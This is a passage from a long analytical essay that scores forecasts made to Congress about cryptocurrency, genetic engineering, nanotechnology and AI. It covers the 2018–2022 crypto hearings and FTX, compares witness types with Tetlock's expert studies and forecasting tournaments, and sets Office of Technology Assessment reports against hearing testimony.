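Roubini wrote that cryptocurrency was "literally collapsing" but gave the senators no price forecast. That description fit the next two months, when Bitcoin fell from about $6,500 to less than $3,500, but a senator who took it as a longer-term forecast would have been badly wrong. He also wrote that Bitcoin would be worth only about $1,200 without price manipulation, a claim that can't be checked because nobody can observe what the price would have been.

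Roubini wrote that Tether, the largest stablecoin, most likely had no backing at all. American regulators found in 2021 that its issuer had held enough ordinary money to back its tokens on only about a quarter of the days they sampled between 2016 and 2018. Roubini was right to be suspicious, but he overstated the problem. Van Valkenburgh didn't discuss stablecoins when he testified, and neither witness prepared the senators for how large Tether would become or how people would use it. By the end of 2025, more than $180 billion worth of its tokens were in circulation. People use them mainly to trade other cryptocurrencies and increasingly to hold dollars in countries with weak currencies.

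Roubini told the committee that he had no financial interest in cryptocurrency and that only his reputation was at stake. This independence was unusual for a witness, but it didn't make him careful. Senator Chris Van Hollen used his time to ask where the economy was heading, and Roubini said that trade wars, higher interest rates and the end of a fiscal stimulus might stall growth by 2020. A recession did begin that year, but it was caused by a pandemic rather than by the factors he had named.

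### Six executives, December 2021

The House Financial Services Committee held its next major hearing on the industry on 8 December 2021, when Bitcoin was worth about $50,000. SIFMA's *HFSC Crypto CEOs Hearing* (2021), a summary by a securities industry trade association, lists six witnesses, all company executives. Allaire returned for Circle. Sam Bankman-Fried had founded FTX, one of the world's largest exchanges. Brian Brooks ran Bitfury, a mining company, and had been the government's acting chief regulator of national banks. The others were Charles Cascarilla of Paxos, Denelle Dixon of the Stellar Development Foundation and Alesia Haas of Coinbase.

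The House Financial Services Committee planned a single panel, according to its staff memorandum, *Digital Assets and the Future of Finance* (2021), so no critic or independent expert spoke after the cryptocurrency executives. Maxine Waters, the committee's chair, was not sympathetic to the industry and may have wanted to question the executives directly, as other committees had done with the heads of social media companies.

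If so, the plan didn't work very well. The Digital Chamber's *House Financial Services Hearing* (2021), an analysis by a cryptocurrency trade group, reports that members greeted the executives with curiosity and "even some encouragement" instead of the scepticism many had expected. Four of the six organisations belonged to the group, which had spent weeks meeting committee members beforehand. According to EY's *House Financial Services Committee questions CEOs on cryptocurrency risks and benefits* (2021), Democrats raised volatility and crime, and the executives disagreed with each other about how the government should regulate them. None of the executives had a reason to ask whether a fellow witness's company was sound.

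*Statement of Brian P. Brooks* (2021) described a financial system that "empowers users over bank CEOs and other powerful central decisionmakers". Sam Bankman-Fried, who sat beside Brooks at the hearing, held that kind of central power at the exchange FTX, and a jury later found that he had been stealing from its users at the time.

A critic might not have known this either, but critics with useful things to say were available. Six days later the Senate Banking Committee heard from Hilary Allen, the law professor who would testify at the minority hearing in 2025. She warned that stablecoins were vulnerable to runs, in which holders rush to cash in before the money runs out. In May 2022 holders abandoned TerraUSD, a stablecoin that relied on software and a sister token instead of dollars, and the two tokens lost about $40 billion in value within days. In March 2023 even USDC briefly fell below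 90 cents, after some of its reserves were trapped in a failing bank.

### FTX's plan and its competitor, May 2022

The House Agriculture Committee oversees futures markets because farmers were their original users. On 12 May 2022, the week TerraUSD collapsed, the committee held a hearing on FTX's plan to change how those markets work.

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. A clearing house stands between the two sides and guarantees payment to whoever gains. It protects itself by collecting a deposit, called margin. In the usual American system, customers trade through brokers. If the price moves against a customer, the broker asks for more margin, typically allows about a day to pay, and covers any shortfall in the meantime.

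FTX wanted its American futures business to deal with customers directly, without brokers. Its software would recalculate every customer's margin every 30 seconds, day and night, and start selling a position automatically as soon as the margin ran short. Suppose a customer deposits $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position in bitcoin futures and must keep at least $500. If the price falls by 5 percent at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the customer has lost $500 and is down to the minimum. Any further fall triggers a sale, whereas a broker would probably have waited until Monday and called to ask for more money.

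Bankman-Fried argued that this was safer, because losses could not build up overnight or over a weekend. His strongest example was a crisis two months earlier at the London Metal Exchange, where the price of nickel rose so fast that the exchange cancelled a day's trades.

Terry Duffy, who ran CME Group, the largest American futures exchange, opposed the plan. Approval by regulators would have given CME a new competitor. Duffy argued that automatic selling could push prices down, leaving more customers short of margin and setting off more automatic selling. He also said that removing brokers would remove their checks on customers and as much as $170 billion of capital that absorbs losses in the present system. By comparison, FTX was offering a guarantee fund of $250 million.

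The committee also heard from a rival exchange company, the brokers' trade association and a cryptocurrency investment firm. All five witnesses worked in or for the trading industry, and none was an independent economist. As a competitor, Duffy had both the expertise and the motive to find flaws in his rival's plan, unlike six executives with a common interest. But legislators could easily dismiss him as an incumbent protecting his business.

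FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Customers had rushed to withdraw money after the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, depended heavily on a token that FTX itself had created. FTX couldn't pay them because it had let Alameda take about $8 billion of customers' money, which was used for trading losses, investments, property and political donations. Earlier that year, Bankman-Fried had told Congress in written testimony that FTX kept customers' assets separate from its own. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

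FTX's collapse didn't prove Duffy right, because the automatic selling he had warned about didn't cause it. The company's programmers had secretly exempted Alameda from automatic selling, so the software never closed the positions of the customer that owed the most. The American futures business that had proposed the plan was also one of the few parts of the group to remain solvent. Federal rules required it to keep customers' money separate, and that money was still there. FTX withdrew the plan on the day it went bankrupt, so nobody found out whether it would have worked.

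Duffy deserves some credit for his broader argument that a market is safer when independent firms check each other. FTX's main exchange, in the Bahamas, acted as its own broker and custodian, and an outside firm in either role might have noticed that the money was missing. But if legislators had done exactly what Duffy wanted, they would have kept FTX's plan out of the American futures market without protecting any customer of the exchange that failed. After the collapse, Duffy said in interviews that he had called Bankman-Fried a fraud in a private conversation with him before the hearing. That would have been a much better forecast, but Duffy didn't make that case in his testimony.

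The closest thing to a test of Duffy's actual argument came on 10 October 2025. After President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, cryptocurrency exchanges automatically closed about $19 billion of customers' positions within a day, and the price of some tokens briefly collapsed. This is what Duffy had described, but most of it happened on foreign exchanges that let customers borrow far more than American rules allow, and the damage did not spread to the wider financial system. That month, CME announced that it would start trading its own cryptocurrency futures around the clock, still through brokers.

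Bankman-Fried still had access to Congress after the May hearing. The House Agriculture Committee's *The Future of Digital Asset Regulation* (2022), the record of a subcommittee hearing six weeks later, includes another statement from him, although he was not a witness.

### After the collapse, December 2022

The House Financial Services Committee planned to question Bankman-Fried on 13 December 2022, but police in the Bahamas arrested him the evening before. That left John Ray to testify. He was a specialist in failed companies who had overseen the liquidation of Enron and had taken over FTX when it went bankrupt. The staff memorandum (House Financial Services Committee, 2022) relied on newspapers and CoinDesk to explain how FTX, Alameda and their token were connected, because journalists had publicly reported details that a year of hearings had missed.

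Ray was the best-informed witness at any of these hearings because he had the company's records, though they were incomplete. He mostly gave members facts rather than forecasts. He said that FTX had used QuickBooks, an accounting package for small businesses, and described the case as "old-fashioned embezzlement" rather than anything sophisticated.

His main forecast was that the estate would not recover all the losses. Whether he was right depends on how you measure the losses. In 2024 a court approved a plan to pay most customers about 119 percent of what their accounts were worth on the day of the bankruptcy. Someone with one bitcoin at FTX had a claim of $16,871 and received about $20,000, but a bitcoin cost more than $90,000 when the payments started in February 2025. Shareholders lost most of their investment.

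Ordinary buyers did badly even where no exchange failed. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, estimated that about three-quarters of people who downloaded cryptocurrency apps between 2015 and 2022 had probably lost money on Bitcoin, because most had joined when the price was high.

### One-sided panels, two-sided panels and a British inquiry

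The 2021 hearing failed because none of the witnesses had a reason to challenge the others. Members could ask hard questions only if they knew what to ask, and the people who could have told them were the witnesses' lobbyists.

Inviting an opposing witness ensures that claims are challenged but doesn't guarantee a balanced picture. In 2018 Roubini presented cryptocurrency to the senators as a scam, and Van Valkenburgh presented it as a revolution. Averaging the two positions wouldn't have helped, because Roubini was right about payments and the weakness of exchanges, while Van Valkenburgh was right that the technology would survive and that investment firms would adopt it. The committee needed a third witness who could say that Bitcoin might become a large, risky investment that few people spent. The Senate Banking Committee repeated the format the day after Ray's testimony. It heard from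 two critics, Allen and the actor Ben McKenzie, along with a policy analyst from the libertarian Cato Institute and the television investor Kevin O'Leary, whom FTX had paid about $15 million to promote it.

At the May 2022 hearing, Duffy and Bankman-Fried, who were competitors, disagreed about brokers and margin, so members heard detailed evidence on those subjects. The more important questions were who held the money at FTX's foreign exchange and whether anyone outside the company had checked, but CME had no commercial reason to raise them.

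The Treasury Committee of the British House of Commons left more room for middle positions. It opened an inquiry into digital currencies in 2018 and, as usual, invited written evidence from anyone. Izabella Kaminska, a *Financial Times* journalist, and Martin Walker of the Center for Evidence-Based Management submitted a critique of tokens that buyers must use to pay for a company's services. Roubini cited it in his testimony to the US Senate. Walker also testified to the committee in person, on a panel with an academic and executives from two blockchain companies. In its report that September, the committee called the market a "Wild West" and recommended regulation, but predicted neither a collapse nor a revolution.

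During a second inquiry, the committee questioned Binance, FTX's largest rival, three days after FTX went bankrupt. In May 2023 it concluded that trading in Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies with no assets behind them resembled gambling, and that the government should regulate it as gambling. The government refused, arguing that this would conflict with international standards. In December 2025 it put forward rules, due to take effect in October 2027, that treat the business as a financial service. The committee was making a recommendation rather than a forecast, but the losses of ordinary buyers suggest that its comparison with gambling was reasonable.

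### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Congress passed its first major cryptocurrency law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. It requires stablecoin issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens and to publish their reserves each month. These rules address Roubini's complaint about Tether and part of Allen's complaint about runs. The act also bars issuers from paying interest. At the hearings before it passed, committees mostly heard from the industry and its lawyers, including Cascarilla of Paxos, one of the six executives from 2021, though Timothy Massad, the former futures regulator, also testified regularly.

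The CLARITY Act, which covers other digital assets, passed the House the same month by 294 votes to 134, about six weeks after the Democrats' minority hearing. The Senate Banking Committee had held a hearing on the subject on 9 July. Four of the six witnesses came from the industry: the head of a trade association and executives from Ripple, Chainalysis and the investment firm Paradigm. The other two were Massad and Richard Painter, a law professor and former White House ethics lawyer who was concerned about officials who own cryptocurrency. This panel was better than the one in 2021 because it included people who could object to the industry's claims, but Massad again had to cover most of the financial risks alone.

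The main opposition in 2026 came from another competitor, the banks. They said that exchanges were getting around the ban on interest by paying "rewards" to customers who held stablecoins, and their trade associations warned that this could draw as much as $6.6 trillion of deposits out of the banking system. That figure was a Treasury advisory committee's estimate of the deposits that might be at risk, not a forecast of how many would move. In January the Senate Banking Committee postponed its markup after Coinbase, which earns money from stablecoins, withdrew its support over proposed limits on rewards. Later that month the Senate Agriculture Committee approved its own version by 12 votes to 11, with every Democrat opposed.

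## Which kinds of witness and forecast did best?

The tables on genetic engineering, nanotechnology, social media and cryptocurrency contain 48 forecasts by 29 witnesses. Of these forecasts, 4 are not yet due and 8 had no workable test. That leaves 36 to compare, of which 23 were right, 8 partly right and 5 wrong.

The 48 forecasts were chosen rather than randomly sampled, so 23 out of 36 is weak evidence of how often witnesses are right in general. Ray Kurzweil and Nouriel Roubini made 11 of the 48.

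In the combined table, "3 of 7 (9)" means witnesses of that kind made nine forecasts, seven of them have a verdict so far, and three of those seven were right. Partly right forecasts count among the seven but not the three. Each forecast appears once, as a timing claim if the witness gave a date or period, as a size claim if it depended on an amount or share, and otherwise as a direction claim.

| Kind of witness | Direction | Timing | Size | All | Wrong |
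|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor or practising scientist | 3 of 3 (5) | 3 of 7 (9) | no forecasts | 6 of 10 (14) | 1 |
| Company executive | no forecasts | 2 of 2 (3) | 0 of 1 (1) | 2 of 3 (4) | 0 |
| Competitor | none scored (1) | no forecasts | no forecasts | none scored (1) | 0 |
| Outside critic | 5 of 9 (10) | 1 of 2 (2) | 1 of 1 (2) | 7 of 12 (14) | 3 |
| Official | none scored (1) | 1 of 1 (1) | no forecasts | 1 of 1 (2) | 0 |
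| Data-gathering researcher | 1 of 1 (1) | no forecasts | no forecasts | 1 of 1 (1) | 0 |
| Advocate, association or think tank | 3 of 4 (5) | 1 of 1 (2) | 1 of 2 (2) | 5 of 7 (9) | 1 |
| Former employee | 1 of 2 (2) | none scored (1) | no forecasts | 1 of 2 (3) | 0 |
| All | 13 of 19 (25) | 8 of 13 (18) | 2 of 4 (5) | 23 of 36 (48) | 5 |

Some of these classifications are judgment calls. John Ray counts as an executive because he was running FTX when he testified, and the forecast that Ralph Merkle and Christine Peterson share counts once, under advocates. Liebe Cavalieri, Ethan Signer and George Wald were scientists, but they count as critics because they came to argue against the research. Scientists and critics did about equally well, with scientists right 6 times out of 10 and critics 7 times out of 12. If those three men counted as scientists, critics would come out ahead, with 4 right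 out of 6 compared with 9 out of 16 for scientists. No other group has enough forecasts to rank.

### Do interested witnesses err in their own favour?

Forecasts in this sample were more accurate when the witness had a fairly clear stake in what legislators did. Nine such witnesses (Baltimore, Nathans, Cape, Smalley, Colvin, Yoke, Zuckerberg, Murck and Van Valkenburgh) made eleven of the scored forecasts. Ten were right and one, Smalley's about cancer drugs, was partly right. The five wrong forecasts came from Wald, Kurzweil, Aftab and Roubini (who made two), none of whom had as clear a stake.

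That probably doesn't mean they were more honest or better informed. Witnesses mostly choose what to predict, and someone with a lot to lose can stick to safe claims. The most damaging thing an interested witness told Congress about cryptocurrency was Sam Bankman-Fried's statement that FTX kept customers' assets separate from its own, which was a claim about current practice rather than a forecast.

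Of the 13 forecasts that were wrong or only partly right, all but one erred in favour of the witness's case, whether or not the witness was paid to make it (the exception was Ray, who expected customers to suffer losses that they mostly escaped). But witnesses rarely volunteer forecasts that hurt their own case, so most errors would favour it anyway. Cavalieri did volunteer one, correctly predicting that bacteria would soon make useful drugs.

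Better evidence of self-serving error comes from medicine, where researchers asked everyone the same questions. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the leaders of new trials for probabilities about their own trials, and 740 replied.

| Outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
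|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment shows a statistically significant benefit | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Trial recruits as many patients as planned | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Trial finishes on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

On two of the three questions, the people running the trials did worse than if they had said 50 percent every time, which would have scored 0.25. They did have some ability to tell which treatments would succeed. Only about one in six of the leaders invited took part. The study also had no comparison group of disinterested forecasters, so it can't separate self-interest from the ordinary habit of underestimating how long things take.

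*Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* compared researchers' forecasts inside and outside their own areas. Researchers were more optimistic that experiments in their own area would replicate, and their average Brier score there was slightly worse, at 0.61 against 0.52 elsewhere. The difference in scores is small enough that it could be due to chance.

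AI is a counter-example. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Company leaders, who had the most to gain from excitement, were only a little too optimistic, while independent researchers and the public expected too little progress. Progress was unusually fast in that period, which favours the most optimistic forecasters, and the same leaders might look much worse after a slowdown.

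### Mechanisms and social effects

The table offers almost no evidence on whether insiders understand a technology but misjudge its effects on society. Of the scientists' 14 forecasts, only Colvin's warning that neglecting safety could derail the nanotechnology industry is mainly about how people would react, and that forecast has no verdict.

Their side remarks fit the idea better. Baltimore understood the biology of K-12 but was wrong that scientists would never agree about the risk. Allaire saw that digital money would spread but built his first business on the wrong kind. Zuckerberg foresaw what AI moderation could do but not how little his company would want to use it. But knowing the science did not determine whether witnesses were right about other matters. Signer, a biologist, correctly predicted how drug companies would price insulin, while Wald, also a biologist, was wrong about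 what Congress would do.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that they were significantly less accurate about a technology's effects than about the technology itself. Expertise in the particular subject made no difference to accuracy. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so.

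Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a recent example of the same pattern. At the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, forecast its progress by the end of the year. Their median forecast for the score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real share. Because they underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, no simple correction would have fixed both forecasts. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate from for real-world effects.

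### Are directions easier to forecast than dates?

Witnesses were right on 13 of 19 direction claims and 8 of 13 timing claims, a difference too small to mean anything. They were right on five of the six vague timing claims ("soon", "many years" or "the far future"), but on only three of the seven that gave a year, decade or number of years, four of which were Kurzweil's. This gap looks like the familiar difficulty of predicting dates, though vague forecasts are also easier to score as correct.

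The clinical trials fit this too. Trial leaders were worst at predicting when their trials would finish, and could barely tell which ones would finish on time. Always giving the general rate for such trials, 27 percent, would have scored about 0.14, compared with the leaders' 0.52.

Comey and Zuckerberg are counter-examples, since both gave dates and were right, though Comey had an election calendar to help him. A forecast of direction can also be riskier than a dated one if it includes the word "ever". Roubini forecast that no company or bank would ever use a public blockchain, which became wrong as soon as one did. A forecast that none would do so before 2023 would have been right.

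Whether a witness predicted change seems to matter at least as much. Eleven of the scored forecasts were that something would not happen, or not for a long time, or that things would stay as they were. Eight of these were right, compared with 15 of the 25 forecasts of change. The eleven include Nathans on epidemics, Colvin on self-replicating machines and Roubini on shops that take cryptocurrency. Wise found no significant difference of this kind in his much larger collection, so the difference here may be due to which forecasts happen to be in the table.

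### Witnesses who report data

Only one scored forecast, Clint Watts's prediction that foreign adversaries would use fake media, came from someone who testified mainly as a researcher gathering evidence. This is partly because such witnesses make few predictions. For example, Amanda Lenhart told members how many teenagers used social networks, and Laura Edelson told them what she could and couldn't measure.

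Testimony that reported measurements has aged well, but comparing it with forecasts is unfair, because an accurate count from 2006 is still accurate in 2026. Numbers that an outsider could trace to a survey or a set of records mostly held up when checked, like Emmett Barkley's infection rates at Fort Detrick. The figure of 50,000 online predators had no source, and the trillion-dollar figure for the nanotechnology market depended on an odd definition. Even a sound number can mislead, as the one-in-five figure for sexual solicitations did when legislators applied it to predatory adults.

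Fye and colleagues found that data also help with forecasting itself, and Kurzweil's extrapolation of computing power worked. But a trend in chip size or speed doesn't show what future chips will be made of, and Kurzweil wrongly expected them to be made of carbon nanotubes.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasting. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, report that he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. By 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts from them, each with a probability, on subjects inside and outside their fields. The experts did barely better, if at all, than well-informed non-experts, and neither group did well compared with simple rules. When the possible outcomes were "better", "same" and "worse", forecasters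 often did worse than if they had given each a one-third chance.

Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. People often leave this out when they summarise the result as experts losing to chimpanzees throwing darts. Having more years of experience or forecasting in one's own field made no difference to accuracy. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of the coronavirus pandemic, is more favourable to specialists. Experts' estimates of infections and deaths were too low and too confident, but still more accurate than those of lay people, even those who were good with numbers.

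Tetlock's experts were also overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that events they were 90 percent sure of happened about 70 percent of the time. The most dramatic forecasters did far worse. In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock reports that optimists gave their rosy ten-year scenarios a 65 percent chance on average, but 15 percent came true. Pessimists gave their bleak ones 70 percent, and 12 percent came true. If every forecast had matched its group's average, the Brier scores would be about 0.38 for the optimists and 0.44 for the pessimists.

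Style of thinking did predict accuracy. Tetlock called people who explain everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and people who draw on many ideas and qualify what they say foxes. Foxes were more accurate, but Tetlock argues that the media prefer hedgehogs because they are more entertaining. A committee chair who wants a clear message from a hearing has a similar reason to invite hedgehogs, though nobody seems to have tested this on witnesses.

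Tschoegl and Armstrong defend inviting some hedgehogs anyway, because their forecasts show the range of plausible outcomes. They describe a rule of thumb that fund managers used with economic forecasters. The managers consulted four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then averaged the six forecasts and checked how widely they varied. Roughly speaking, the 2018 Senate hearing on cryptocurrency had an optimistic hedgehog and a pessimistic one, but no foxes.

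Tetlock later found people who forecast consistently well in tournaments and called them superforecasters. Even they are far from perfect. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes a current index where perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50 percent to everything scores 50. A typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and an ordinary person 62.8. Someone could match the superforecaster's score by giving a 68.9 percent chance to each event on a list, if every event then happened.

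### Specialists against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 specialists and superforecasters. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend formula.

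Both groups underestimated how well AI would do. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
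| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad question, the specialists' probability gives a Brier score of about 0.84 and the superforecasters' about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. An earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers had become better at predicting test scores by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating them.

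Specialists were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove about 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did, while superforecasters were off by a factor of about 32. In both fields specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, and a legislator in 2022 could not have known that in advance.

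AI specialists sometimes underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

The tournament's organisers had also hoped that the two groups would persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more worried about long-run dangers, especially from AI, and that four months of discussion with incentives to argue well barely changed either group's views. The short-run results haven't settled the disagreement, because accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with how much long-run danger a person expected.

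Events seem to have changed people's minds more than arguments did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a separate panel, which the institute questioned in 2025 and again in spring 2026. By the second survey, both experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates of how much AI would change society by 2040, and superforecasters had raised theirs about twice as much. The panel also forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Both groups' median answers were about three and a half hours. In May, before the survey closed, a model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

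## Do permanent technical advice offices do better than hearings?

A witness at a hearing speaks for a few minutes and answers some questions. A permanent advice office, which studies technology for a legislature, can spend months on the same subject. Congress had one, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), from 1972 to 1995.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment partly because members distrusted witnesses with a stake in the outcome. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often relied on testimony from "the very scientists who will spend the money", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Members also wanted their own experts to counter those of the president's agencies.

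### How OTA worked

A study usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could act alone or on behalf of the ranking minority member or a majority of the committee. Ordinary members could not request one. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set OTA's policies and approved its studies. OTA's director sat on the board without a vote, and the board's chairmanship alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The majority party therefore had less control over a study than a committee chair has over a witness list.

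The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a small staff, which Congress capped at 130 employees for 1978 and later at 143, and it depended heavily on contractors and outside advisers. The panel for OTA's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) had 13 members, including university biologists, a lawyer, a trade union's health and safety official and an executive from a seed company. Another member was Ronald Cape of Cetus, who had testified to Ray Thornton's subcommittee in 1977. Sixty other people reviewed drafts. OTA allowed experts with a stake in the subject to serve alongside people with different interests, but its own staff decided what to publish.

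In Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, said the office made policy recommendations in its first assessment and then stopped. After that it set out options and their likely consequences. For example, the 1981 report lists seven options for how the government could promote biotechnology, ranging from creating a federal institute to leaving most of the work to industry. OTA noted that an institute could coordinate research but would overlap with existing agencies. Members of both parties could use such a list, but it didn't help them choose among the options.

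### What OTA's staff thought was wrong with it

In 1992 the director of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) authorised five employees to examine the quality of the office's policy analysis. For *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), they reviewed 18 reports, asked four former congressional staff to evaluate 12, and interviewed current congressional staff and outside experts.

Nearly everyone asked thought highly of OTA. Congressional staff generally considered its reports objective, with some lapses, but were less happy with how readable and timely they were. The former staff found a third of their 12 reports extremely difficult to use. The OTA team found that eight of its 18 had no index, and that some made their findings and options very hard to find. Most current congressional staff said they had time to read only the summary. The team was judging its own employer, and OTA's program managers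 had picked the 18 reports, so the real problems may have been somewhat worse.

OTA could be slow, as its genetics study shows. In 1976, thirty representatives asked for a study of recombinant DNA. The board approved the genetics assessment as one of seven priorities for 1978, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The report came out in April 1981, too late for the decision that had prompted the request. By then Thornton had held his twelve days of hearings, the bills to regulate the research had died, and the National Institutes of Health had relaxed its guidelines.

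OTA finished other work faster. It held its workshop on miniaturisation in February 1991 and published its report that November. Its staff also answered questions between reports. When Congress was rewriting the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, Blair says, both parties asked OTA to model how specific provisions would affect individual states. Hearing witnesses can't easily do that kind of analysis after they have testified.

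### Ten forecasts from two OTA reports

The first six forecasts in the table come from the 1981 genetics report and the other four from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Miniaturization Technologies* (1991). Like the witnesses' forecasts, they are a selection of clear ones and are scored by the same rules.

| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The drug industry will probably gain more from genetic engineering than any other | Engineered drugs among the world's best-selling medicines | Right |
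| Engineered plants and animals will take longer than microbes | First engineered food crop 12 years after insulin | Right |
| Commercial production of human insulin, human growth hormone and interferon will be possible in about 5 years | US approvals in 1982, 1985 and 1986 | Right |
| The engineered vaccine most likely to be produced is for foot-and-mouth disease | Hepatitis B vaccine in 1986, but no US licence for foot-and-mouth until 2012 | Wrong |
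| Within 20 years engineered microbes could make over 100 listed compounds more cheaply | True of some drugs and enzymes, but not of most bulk chemicals | Partly right |
| Techniques for choosing the sex of livestock will be in limited use in 10–20 years | Sexed cattle semen on sale in Britain by 2000 | Right |
| Memory chips will hold a billion bits around 2000 | Prototypes by 1996 and sales by about 2003 | Right |
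| The smallest features on chips will be about 0.1 micron sometime after 2000 | 0.09-micron manufacturing by 2004 | Right |
| Chip factories will cost over $1 billion | Several by the late 1990s | Right |
| The problems of building practical computers from molecules probably won't be solved in the 1990s | Still unsolved in 2000 | Right |

Eight of OTA's ten forecasts were right, compared with 23 of the 36 scored forecasts by witnesses. On genetics there was no real difference, with OTA right on four of six and the 1977 witnesses on seven of ten. On miniaturisation OTA was right on all four, while the nanotechnology witnesses were right on three of seven.

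OTA's questions about miniaturisation were also easier. The number of transistors on a chip had been growing nearly a hundredfold each decade, and OTA mostly extended the trend. It was more careful than Kurzweil about what would follow. It wrote that progress beyond 0.1 micron was uncertain and named several technologies that might be used to get there.

The genetics report had a different advantage, which was that OTA published it four years after the witnesses testified. Bacteria had first made human insulin in the meantime, so OTA could give an estimate for each product instead of saying, as Liebe Cavalieri had to in 1977, that bacteria would "perhaps" make drugs in the near future.

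Those estimates came from a contractor, Genex, a genetic engineering company that stood to gain from optimistic forecasts. Its timetable left out the time needed for regulatory approval. This made little difference for insulin, but Genex also gave five years for bovine growth hormone, which makes cows produce more milk, and American regulators didn't approve that until 1993. Its worst forecast was about the 100 compounds. Methane, the main component of natural gas, accounted for $12.6 billion of their combined market of about $27 billion a year, and nearly all commercial methane still comes out of the ground. Review by 60 outsiders evidently did not remove Genex's bias, although the timetable did appear in an appendix with its assumptions stated.

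The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reports that OTA also found the early fears of dangerous new microbes largely ill-founded, though it didn't call the techniques risk-free. That judgment has held up well. But Daniel Nathans had given Congress much the same reassurance about laboratory *E. coli* in 1977, when members still had to decide whether to pass a law. According to the OTA report's summary, genetic engineering may lower production costs, but it was Ethan Signer, a hostile witness, who had warned that drug companies would not pass the savings on.

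### What OTA said about molecular machines

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) covered Eric Drexler's molecular machines better than the hearings did. It gave them two pages in 1991. It invited Drexler to its workshop and sent drafts to him, Ralph Merkle, physicists, chip engineers and government scientists. It then told Congress that supporters expected the technology in 10 to 30 years and that other people's estimates ranged from centuries to "never".

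The earliest date was for a "protoassembler", a molecular machine that could build other molecular machines. OTA, citing Drexler, predicted one in 5 to 10 years. Even with a 30 percent margin, that forecast expired in 2004, and nobody has built one.

OTA found surprisingly little published criticism of these ideas and suggested that scientists might be reluctant to denounce new concepts in print. So Christine Peterson's statement to the House in 2003 that she had found no substantive objection did not mean that most experts agreed with her. OTA also advised that regulation would be premature and that the first protoassembler might be the time to reconsider, which still looks sensible thirty-five years later.

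A member who read the two pages would have understood the dispute better than one who listened to Drexler at the 1992 Senate hearing or to the 2003 House panel. But OTA did not say which side was more likely to be right. The range "ten years to never" can hardly turn out wrong, and a bipartisan office that avoids taking sides will probably produce many ranges like it.

### Why Congress closed OTA

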